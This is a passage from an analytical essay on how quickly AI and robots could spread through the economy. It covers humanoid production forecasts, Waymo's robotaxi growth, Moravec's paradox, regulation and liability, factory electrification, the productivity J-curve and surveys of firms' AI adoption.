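Humanoids are much rarer. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They warn against extrapolating this growth, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing and most humanoids can't yet do much useful work.

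Manufacturers' plans are a poor guide too. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to make 5,000 humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, which is three times world production in 2025. It also says that Agility Robotics has a factory able to make more than 10,000 a year, but Denain and Rivière put the factory's actual output at 150 to 500.

Robot demonstrations have improved quickly. In 2023 RT-2, a model from Google DeepMind, succeeded at 62 percent of tasks it had not trained on, nearly twice its predecessor's rate, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026). A year later the company Physical Intelligence showed a model that could fold laundry, assemble boxes and bag groceries. Demonstrations show what a robot can do, but a customer also needs to know how often it fails. At RT-2's success rate, a robot that does 500 tasks in a shift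 would fail 190 times. At a 99.9 percent success rate, it would fail about once every two shifts, and one person could look after many robots. RT-2's result is too old to describe the robots of 2026, and success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare because each chooses its own tasks.

Training data is scarcer for robots than for chatbots. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but nobody had stored a similar record of how hands move and how hard they press. Developers create such records by having people steer robots remotely. If all 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 recorded 2,000 hours each per year, they would collect 32 million hours a year, or about 5,500 years of one person's waking life.

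That would be plenty for a machine that learned as efficiently as a person. Trammell and Korinek suggest that people may need about 10,000 times less data than current AI, and they cite evidence that the amount of data AI needs has halved roughly every year. At that pace the gap would close in about 13 years, or sooner if AI took over the research, as Forethought thinks possible. Robots that paid for themselves through their work would also collect data at no extra cost.

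### How many robots industry could build

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although car makers could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them go to humanoids.

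They conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and might reach 5 to 10 million. Their historical comparisons support rapid growth. American fighter plane production grew by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime funding.

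Labour would not be the main obstacle at this stage. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and at most 120,000 to run them. Robots that build robots would start to matter later, once industry wanted hundreds of millions. The estimates leave out this effect and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion.

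If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, even a year's production of 10 million would replace only a little over 1 percent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Prices would probably fall as production grew to that level. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that costs drop by 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar power, so a thousandfold increase would cut the price of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000.

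### Self-driving cars

Driving is the physical job that companies have tried hardest to automate, and for years their forecasts were wrong. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, with a few hundred cars at most. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

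Waymo's service then expanded quickly, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). That is a doubling roughly every seven months. The company operates in 15 American cities (InsideEVs, *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*). It doesn't publish its fleet by city, but Bloomberg estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*), which would mean about 20 paid rides per car per day. In California, passengers took a record 1.53 million rides in September, although the cars drove nearly half their miles empty (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

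The slow start and fast expansion happened partly because safety is hard to prove with a small fleet. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need them to drive about 250 million miles without a death. At 150 miles a day per car, that would take 100 cars 46 years and 3,600 cars about 15 months. General-purpose robots could also start slowly and then expand fast, and this could happen sooner in warehouses, where a mistake usually means a broken box.

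Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but the cars still make mistakes few people would. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company suspended paid freeway rides in every city that had them, as the Bulgarian newspaper Сега reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026). City rides continued. When one car makes a mistake, regulators may restrict the whole fleet, because all the cars run the same software.

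Most of the missed forecasts were about when the technology would work, so they are evidence of how long capable AI takes to arrive, not how fast it spreads afterwards. The years since 2020 are a better test of that spread. In six years Waymo went from part of one city to 15 cities, but its fleet is tiny compared with the roughly 290 million vehicles registered in the United States. If the fleet doubled every year, it would reach a million cars in about eight years. InsideEVs mentions a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027, which would require doubling every six or seven months. Waymo missed a similar target that it announced in 2018, for up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of the start of production.

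A driverless taxi service still employs people. Lyft cleans, charges and maintains Waymo's cars in Nashville at an 80,000-square-foot depot. Its finance chief, Michael Brous, expects robotaxis to take "a long time" to become widespread and blames hardware, regulation, operating problems and public hostility to AI (Sriram, *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end*). Better AI would make only the hardware and operating problems much easier to solve.

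### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers can easily do many things that people find hard, such as mathematics, but have difficulty with things that a small child can do, such as walking across a cluttered room. If this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, persists, AI could take over office work long before it could lay bricks or repair a furnace.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any job with enough computing power, and labour's share of income eventually falls to zero. Bara adds Moravec's paradox by assuming that physical tasks need far more computing than cognitive ones. In this version, workers can keep a share of income permanently only if some essential physical task would need infinite computing, or if the world's supply of computing stops growing.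 Otherwise, the paradox only delays automation.

These tasks are unlikely to require infinite computation, because people already do them with a brain. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 computations a second, which is at the bottom of Bara's range for robots. People might still do some tasks because a good enough mechanical hand is too expensive or because patients want a human nurse. Trammell and Korinek expect cost to be a temporary obstacle, since wages rise as an economy grows and eventually make even an expensive robot worth buying.

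Bara illustrates the delay with an economy in which an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. If computing grows by 22 percent a year, AI takes over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. But the computing power of the world's Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months, according to Trammell and Korinek. At that rate, AI takes over the physical work after 22 years. If the computing needed for a given task also halves every year, as it has for many AI capabilities, AI takes over the physical work after 12 years.

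Bara also seems to have used the world's computing capacity per second as its capacity per year. Correcting this would cut the 92 years to about six, even at his own growth rate, although his example has only 500,000 workers and a real economy would need much more computing. The example therefore shows how a delay could arise but is almost no help in estimating how long it would last.

But the case for slow change doesn't depend on a permanent limit. If robots take 20 years to master the last essential jobs on a building site, construction could hold back the rest of industry for most of that time. Binder replies that people could do the missing work. If they still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before industry needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one. The weak-link formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain for the same share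 of tasks at σ = 0.3, mainly because it assumes people stay in their old jobs. The actual gain depends on how quickly people can retrain, perhaps with an AI giving instructions through a headset.

How soon industry can expand itself also depends on which tasks robots still can't do. Factories can multiply without robot babysitters or singers, so a lack of them would limit what people can buy but not how many factories there are. But new plants do need electricians to connect substations and mechanics to repair rolling mills. If robots learn that work late, the self-expanding economy will start late too, even if millions of humanoids are already carrying boxes.

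## Regulation, liability and the reorganisation of firms

A steel company with robots that can build and repair a rolling mill still needs permits for the site, someone who accepts responsibility for accidents, and managers who know how to organise the work. These needs illustrate three ways institutions slow the adoption of AI. Some rules forbid a use of AI or delay it until an official approves it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can make a firm refuse a use that no rule forbids. A legal, safe use may still be unprofitable until the firm has reorganised its work.

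### A drug, a scan and a loan

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) imagines that AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs. He writes that until the FDA, the American drug regulator, improves, the number of new medicines will depend on the rate of approval, not discovery. He gives no figures, and the FDA's review is only a small part of the wait. It usually takes about a year or less, while trials in people often take six or seven. Suppose a drug needs three years of laboratory work, seven of trials and one of review. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, the total would fall from 11 years to eight, whereas an instant FDA decision would reduce it only to ten. Most of the delay comes from the trials, which involve finding patients, treating them and waiting for results.

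AI could increase the number of new drugs without making any trial faster. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI helped companies choose better candidates, and three in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce three times as many medicines. Ten times as many candidates of the usual quality would help much less, because companies couldn't test them all.

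Radiology is a likely example of liability slowing the effects of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would read scans better within five years. Narayanan notes in his slides that forecasters expect radiology to grow for decades, though apparently not because radiologists have any known skill at which they beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Part of a radiologist's job is to sign the report and take responsibility for it.

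Courts usually compare a doctor's conduct with what competent colleagues would have done, which can make a safer machine more expensive for a hospital. Suppose radiologists miss ten serious illnesses in 20,000 scans, and courts find negligence in only one case because a competent radiologist could have missed the other nine. AI working alone misses only five, but courts hold the hospital liable for all five because it departed from normal practice. At $400,000 a case, the hospital pays $1.6 million more in damages. If it saves $40 a scan on radiologists, or $800,000 in total, switching to AI leaves it $800,000 worse off, even though the number of missed illnesses halves.

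The same hospital would gain $1 million if courts treated the AI's mistakes as leniently as the doctors'. An AI company that was confident enough in its product could also promise to pay the damages itself. Once most hospitals use AI, a hospital that doesn't may look negligent, so liability could delay adoption for years and then speed it up. Professional licensing is harder to get around. American states generally require a licensed engineer to approve the structural drawings of large buildings, so a builder can't replace the engineer, however much insurance it buys.

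A bank that wants to approve loans faster may face neither problem. Suppose it takes three weeks to decide on a business loan. Staff spend ten hours working on the application, which otherwise waits for weekly meetings in three departments. An AI agent that does the ten hours of work in one hour saves the customer about a day. To decide on the same day, the bank has to abolish the meetings and let one employee approve the loan with the agent's help. It must then rewrite its rules on who may approve what, satisfy its auditors and find other work for the staff who attended the meetings.

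### Why high-stakes uses spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these uses rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor found none based on the Transformer.

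They think a major reason is that developers can't easily foresee how a complex model will behave in every situation. Their main example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In old records, a prescription predicted sepsis well because it showed that a doctor had already recognised the illness, so it couldn't help warn a doctor who hadn't.

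Hospitals were already using the tool when its faults came to light, so the example is a good argument for caution but weak evidence that hospitals are cautious. The survey of 50 uses may not show that safety concerns hold back complex models. Officials may keep their simple formulas because complex models are hardly better at predicting how one person's life will go. If so, more accurate AI might spread faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

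They also point to regulation, such as the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. They support such rules in principle but find it credible that existing ones are burdensome enough to cause "runaway bureaucracy". They predict that diffusion will remain slow wherever the stakes are high.

### Slow sectors and the policies behind them

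Cowen argues more broadly that a large part of the economy adopts any new technology slowly. Baumol's cost disease has long moved spending towards less productive sectors, many of which governments run or subsidise. To convince an AI enthusiast, he suggests a visit to a faculty senate, where a university's professors debate its policies. He adds that people will soon be the weak link wherever they work with AI, because they won't be clever enough to notice how much better each new model is.

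Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. If growth rises from 2 to 2.5 percent, incomes after 30 years will be about 16 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. That is a small change for a technology he describes as something out of *Star Trek*, though he expects compounding to make the world very different within a few decades.

In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado named four large sectors that he didn't expect AI to transform: housing, energy, transport and health. He argued that policy holds them back more than technology does. Land-use rules limit house building, and the internet didn't break the American estate agents' cartel, as he had once expected it to. Regulation delays energy and transport projects. In health care, the cost per patient of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000, mostly because of dysfunction in the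 industry. He did expect AI to transform the media, but they make up only about 2 percent of the world economy.

Housing shows how policy can cancel the benefit of a better technology. Suppose a new home in a popular city sells for $800,000, of which $300,000 pays for construction and $500,000 for land with permission to build. Robots then halve construction costs. If the city still allows only 1,000 new homes a year, buyers compete for the same number of homes, so the price stays at $800,000 and landowners can charge $150,000 more. If the city allows unlimited building, competition between builders passes the saving on to buyers.

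Policy in these sectors can't by itself stop the rest of the economy from changing quickly. Ramani and Wang estimate that the same four sectors produce over a third of American output. Suppose a third of the economy keeps growing by 1 percent a year while AI makes the other two thirds grow by 10 percent. The table shows the whole economy's growth, calculated with the weak-link formula.

| Time after the change | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 1/2 |
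|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7% | 7% |
| After 10 years | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| After 20 years | 1.3% | 3.4% |

Growth is very fast at first and then slows because spending moves to the sectors that policy holds back. If those sectors made up two thirds of the economy, growth would start at 4 percent. So Dourado's argument is a better reason to expect a limit on AI's total effect than to expect little effect in the first ten years.

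The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* (2026) argues that new ideas alone won't overcome such obstacles. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity grew slowly. The article relies on research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed American firms' research spending, patents and growth for more than four decades. They found that firms now get, if anything, more ideas per dollar, and that an idea helps a firm grow about as much as it used to. But the part of growth that all firms share, whatever their ideas, has fallen. Other economists often conclude from the slow growth that ideas are getting harder to find, as Jones and Tonetti assume in their model.

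Nobody has fully explained that fall. The Economic Innovation Group cites a finding that federal regulation alone can't explain it. The group suggests that ideas spread more slowly from the best firms to the others, that slower growth of the labour force has led to fewer new firms, and that big companies use political connections to hold back competitors. AI could help with the first two problems. Digital workers could make up for a shortage of human ones, and a reader of the article points out that AI systems can pass on all they know by copying themselves, but neither would weaken a company's political connections.

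### How factory owners learned to use electricity

The best-known case of slow reorganisation is the electrification of American factories. In the 1880s a steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines below. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the shafts turned all day even if most of the machines were idle, that the machines had to stand in rows beneath them, and that one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

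At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The table shows how owners later used more and smaller motors.

| System | What each motor drove | What the owner had to change | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line shaft drive | The old shafts, with up to a thousand machines or more | Only the source of power | Power could come from a distant, cheaper source |
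| Group drive | A short shaft for one group of machines | The grouping of the machines | Less friction, and idle groups could stop |
| Unit drive | A single machine | The building, its layout and the way people worked | Materials moved faster, and one section could change without stopping the rest |

Most of the productivity gain came with unit drive. Without heavy overhead shafts, companies could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. But this took a long time. According to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then by more than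 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 industry groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this history as evidence that diffusion takes decades, since the gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. But reorganisation caused only part of the delay. Many owners had steam-powered factories that still worked and weren't worth replacing. Electricity was also expensive for large users, and its real price fell substantially only after 1914–17. Then, after mass immigration from Europe ended, real industrial wages rose to 50 to 70 percent above their level a decade earlier, which gave companies a strong reason to use workers more efficiently.

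To estimate how long change will take once capable AI exists, it may be better to count from the arrival of cheap electric power, in about 1915, than from the opening of Edison's first station. The surge in productivity began within five years of that later date. Five years is probably too short an estimate for AI, because engineers had already spent decades learning what electric motors could do. But the 40 years counted from Edison's station is probably too long, since for much of that time electricity wasn't good or cheap enough to replace steam.

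### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity seem to fall before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make goods worth $10 million a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10 percent. The ten workers have produced valuable new procedures and skills, but accountants record the spending on these as a cost rather than an investment. Two years later the same 100 workers make goods worth $12 million. Measured productivity is now 20 percent above its starting level, but the statistics don't show that part of the gain is a return on the earlier investment.

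The effect can be large for a whole economy. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his co-authors calculated that productivity in 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure once they counted such hidden investment. The AITG paper calls the J-curve the "definitive answer" to where the returns on AI are, meaning that they are delayed. That goes too far, because a firm wasting its money on AI looks the same during the dip as one investing wisely, and only later growth can tell them apart. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a similar curve among large American companies. Those that had only begun to build AI into their work were 1 to 3 percent less profitable than companies without it, while those that used it most deeply were about 6 percent more profitable. But profitable companies may have more money to spend on AI, and the paper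 makes no claim about cause.

### What happened in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the J-curve inside individual manufacturers, using US Census Bureau surveys that they helped design. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. This was before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly things like cameras that detect faulty products and software that predicts sales or breakdowns.

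The researchers scored each plant on how widely it used AI and compared plants similar in size, equipment, management and other technology. Plants that scored one standard deviation higher (a common measure of how much scores vary) got 1.33 percent less output from the same inputs. The true loss could be larger, since well-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI.

To allow for this, McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers about what kept them from using AI. Plants whose managers didn't name a lack of AI expertise used more AI. If this answer is related to productivity only through AI use, it can be used to estimate AI's own effect, which is then a productivity loss of about 44 percent. The researchers warn that this estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on expertise. It could be wrong even for those plants. Some managers may not have mentioned expertise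 because they had never looked into AI, and they may have run their plants differently in other ways too. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of the J-curve, but the December 2025 draft no longer presents these estimates as definitive.

The losses were more than an accounting effect. Plants that used more AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants suffered most, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well. In an earlier study, one such practice was a whiteboard where assembly workers noted problems for engineers to fix. A plant that relies on AI to find faults may stop using the whiteboard and lose the workers' knowledge.

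Later results were better. Among younger plants, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2 percent more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years, while employment in the sector fell 1.5 percent. These figures exclude firms that didn't survive, and the data end in 2022, so the researchers can't say how long the dip lasts. Still, some plants started growing faster within four years, much sooner than the decades electrification took.

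About 43 percent of the manufacturing managers said that cost had prevented or delayed AI use, 28 percent had trouble finding a use for it, 12 percent lacked expertise and 9 percent mentioned employees' attitudes. Only about 1 percent named uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. A survey of hospitals would probably give very different results, and so might a survey of factories that wanted to let AI agents run their equipment.

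### New firms, lighter rules and AI consultants

A new firm doesn't have to reorganise, because it can design its work around AI from the start. The better results of young plants support this argument. If AI-based firms begin with 1 percent of an industry's sales and double their share every year, they will have more than half in under six years. The Economic Innovation Group's evidence suggests slower change, since fewer new firms enter American markets than before and fewer of them grow quickly. But those trends come from a time when growth required hiring. A firm run largely by AI agents could take many customers without hiring many people, though it would still need a licence to open a bank or a hospital.

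Companies can also move to countries with lighter rules. If one country let AI diagnose patients without a doctor's signature and the results were good, doctors and patients elsewhere would hear about it. Competition would add pressure to loosen rules in export industries, because a manufacturer that loses sales to a less regulated foreign rival can ask its own government for the same freedom. It would add little pressure in house building, schools and most medical care, which people buy locally. A drug company still needs approval in the largest markets to recover its costs, but a trial in a country that approves trials quickly can help it get that approval if the trial meets those markets' standards.

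An older firm could ask AI to plan the reorganisation. In the 1920s American manufacturers learned the assembly line partly from Henry Ford, who made its design public, as David and Wright report. An AI agent could make such copying much faster by studying hundreds of firms, testing a new process in a simulation and writing instructions for every employee. An agent might also have warned the older plants to keep their whiteboards. At the bank, an agent could design a same-day loan process in an afternoon, but it couldn't abolish the weekly meetings unless the people who attend them agreed or a senior manager overruled them.

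### Faster applications and cheaper objections

AI can speed up permits too. Suppose a permit for a power line takes 24 months: ten for the developer's studies, eight for the authority's review, and six for public comments and appeals. If AI agents help finish the studies and the review in a total of three months, the whole process takes nine. Some studies can't go that fast, for example if biologists have to watch the birds along the route for a full breeding season.

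However, opponents can use the same agents. A neighbour who once wrote a one-page letter can now send a long, well-researched objection that cites earlier court cases. American agencies have to answer significant objections or risk losing in court. If each objection takes an official three hours, 20 take 60 hours and 1,000 take 3,000, well over a year's work for one person. Agents could sort the objections and draft most of the answers, but a single strong objection may still lead to a lawsuit, and the developer then has to wait for a judge.

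Who benefits depends on what happens while a dispute is unresolved. Cheaper objections help opponents if construction can't start until a court has dealt with every objection, while cheaper applications help the developer if a permit takes effect automatically unless the authority refuses it by a deadline. Injury lawsuits could also become cheaper. The hospital in the example above would then face more claims over missed illnesses, including some that patients don't bring today because a lawyer costs too much.

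### Changing the rules

Governments can change rules quickly when delay does obvious harm. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine for emergency use 11 months later. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The pandemic also sped up large trials, because so many people were catching the virus that researchers could soon tell who was protected. A trial of a drug for a disease that develops over ten years can't go nearly as fast, even if officials are just as determined.

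Governments have also changed rules for new technologies without an emergency. Electricity became cheap in the 1910s partly because states largely took over the regulation of power companies from towns, which helped the companies build large regional networks. The EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

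But pressure can also make rules stricter, as California's freeway ban on Waymo's driverless cars shows. A faulty AI system harms identifiable people, who can go to court and appear on television. Most people who would have benefited from an earlier approval never find out. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving too early than too late. Success abroad could change this by showing voters what they are missing.

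### When a delay is worth having

Some of these delays prevent harm, so shortening them isn't always a gain. A longer independent test could have found the fault in Epic's sepsis tool before doctors encountered it. Safety rules can also help a technology spread. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast, and traders continued to use algorithms. Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI, so a badly tested product may delay the good ones that follow it.

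Whether a test is worth the wait depends on how likely a serious fault is and how quickly people would notice it. Suppose hospitals can introduce a diagnostic tool now or test it for a year first. If the tool works, it saves 1,000 lives a year. If it has a hidden fault, it causes 3,000 deaths before hospitals notice and withdraw it at the end of the year. With a 50 percent chance of a fault, introducing it now would cause a net 1,000 deaths on average, so the hospitals should test it first. With a 10 percent chance, introducing it now would save a net 600 lives on average, and waiting a year to test it would lose that benefit. If hospitals could detect the fault and withdraw the tool within a month, the fault would cause only 250 deaths, and immediate use would save a net 375 lives on average even with a 50 percent chance of a fault.

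## What would test the claim, and the results so far

Nobody can run a trial of AI on a whole economy, so economists have to work out from surveys and national accounts why it has changed so little so far. Friction may be holding back AI that is already good enough, or AI may not be good enough yet, and both explanations predict small effects today. Both sides also expect some delay, so believers in rapid change can say that the AI wasn't ready, and believers in slow change can say that the decades they expect it to take aren't over.

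To test the claim, people have to agree beforehand on what would show that AI can do most cognitive work. One way would be a trial in which several firms give AI agents the same accounts, instructions and access as new employees for three months, and outside assessors compare the results with those of real new employees. Sarma and colleagues similarly write that people who expect long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own. The time AI takes to spread through the economy would be measured from when agents passed such a test in most kinds of office work, not only in software.

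### Comparing places with more and less friction

National averages combine offices where an AI agent could start work tomorrow with hospitals where it could not, so researchers can learn more by comparing places that use the same AI but face different amounts of friction. The table shows what they would see under each explanation.

| Explanation | Gain where friction is low | Gain where friction is high | When a better model comes out |
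|---|---|---|---|
| AI isn't good enough yet | Small | Small | Gains rise in both |
| Friction holds back good AI | Large | Small | Gains rise mostly where friction is low |
| Good AI overcomes friction | Large | Large after a short delay | Gains rise quickly in both |

Accounting would be a good industry for testing the claim, because researchers could compare new and old firms that use the same model and have similar clients, and count how many clients each accountant serves. If new firms doubled that number while old firms raised it by 5 percent, the model would be good enough, and the old firms' habits and software would be the obstacle. If both gained 5 percent, the model would more likely be the cause of the small gain. Founders of new firms may be unusually keen on AI, which could skew the comparison, so researchers should also track both groups when a better model comes out, since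 old and new firms can get it on the same day.

Most published data show only who uses AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found more use at younger and more productive firms. The finding that young American factories grew faster after adopting AI comes closer to testing the claim, but those factories were using the AI of 2021.

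New plants usually have better equipment than old ones, so their higher output is weak evidence of AI's effect. Researchers would need to compare new plants with and without AI control, and old plants with and without it. If AI raised output by 20 percent at new plants but 5 percent at old ones, three quarters of the possible gain at the old plants would have to wait until new ones replaced them. Too few plants have handed control to AI for such a comparison yet.

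Comparing animal and human medicine would test whether regulation slows the adoption of AI. Reading a dog's X-ray is much like reading a person's, but American law doesn't require makers of veterinary devices to get FDA approval before selling them. If AI replaces the specialists who read scans for vets years before it replaces hospital radiologists, rules and liability are probably the reason. Slow adoption by vets wouldn't prove that the AI was bad, however, because vets have smaller budgets.

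Regulation has not stopped American health care firms from using AI for some of their work. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks a Census Bureau survey, reports that 27.6 percent of health and social care firms used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all firms. Nursing homes and similar facilities used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices. But a practice that uses AI to write up notes counts the same as one that lets AI diagnose patients, and people who expect AI's economic effects to be slow predict a long delay only for diagnosis.

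AI has advanced further in digital work than in physical work, as both sides expected. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports on a McKinsey survey in which 12 percent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives and found the largest productivity gains in high-skill services and finance.

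Share prices give a much larger figure for software. In *The AI productivity boom has begun*, Mukherjee describes research by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists on companies such as eBay and Airbnb, which employ many programmers but don't sell software. The economists measured how closely the companies' shares followed an index of AI stocks, and how this varied with spending on programmers. They concluded that between November 2022 and December 2025 AI had raised investors' estimate of programmers' productivity by the equivalent of a permanent 32.6 percent increase. This figure measures investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

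The gap between digital and physical sectors isn't enough to tell whether friction or AI's own limits are holding back the physical ones, because AI is also worse at physical work. A fairer test would compare the same office task in both kinds of company. If an agent could process nine tenths of a software company's invoices but only a fifth of a builder's, the builder's records and systems would be the likely obstacles.

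### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it widened the question from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Kent Applied shows that the share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in the middle of that month to 21.8 percent in late July 2026 and 24.6 percent in early October. That is about eight percentage points a year. If the rise continued at that rate, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029, or about a year earlier if use followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies.

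The wording changed again after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes the new question, which asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first results after the change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise in "do not know" answers. Two weeks later, the yes share was 25.0 percent.

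Short dips in this series have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14 to 12 percent. Willison repeated the analysis a year later and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, up from around 30 percent in February. The survey's broader question raised the reported share, but it can't explain the rise since February.

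Other sources give very different numbers because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with surveys of workers and executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, also weights the bureau's survey answers by number of employees. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. Goldman Sachs surveyed former participants in its training programme for small businesses, as reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The OECD figures cover mostly rich countries and come from Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

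| Who | What counts as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, each counted once | Any business function in the past two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms, weighted by employees | Any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers | Generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US executives' firms, weighted by employees | Any AI at the firm | November 2025 | 78% |
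| Ramp's business customers | Paying for AI | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Goldman Sachs programme's small firms | Any use | August 2026 | 86% |
| Firms in OECD countries | Any use | 2025 | 20.3% |

Differences in the firms each survey represents explain only part of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18 percent at the end of 2025 and the executives' 78 percent, though Allen thinks they explain most of it. Companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workers. When the Census researchers weighted their results by employees, their figure rose from 18 to 32 percent, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as executives counting any use of AI while the person who fills in a government form counts only important uses.

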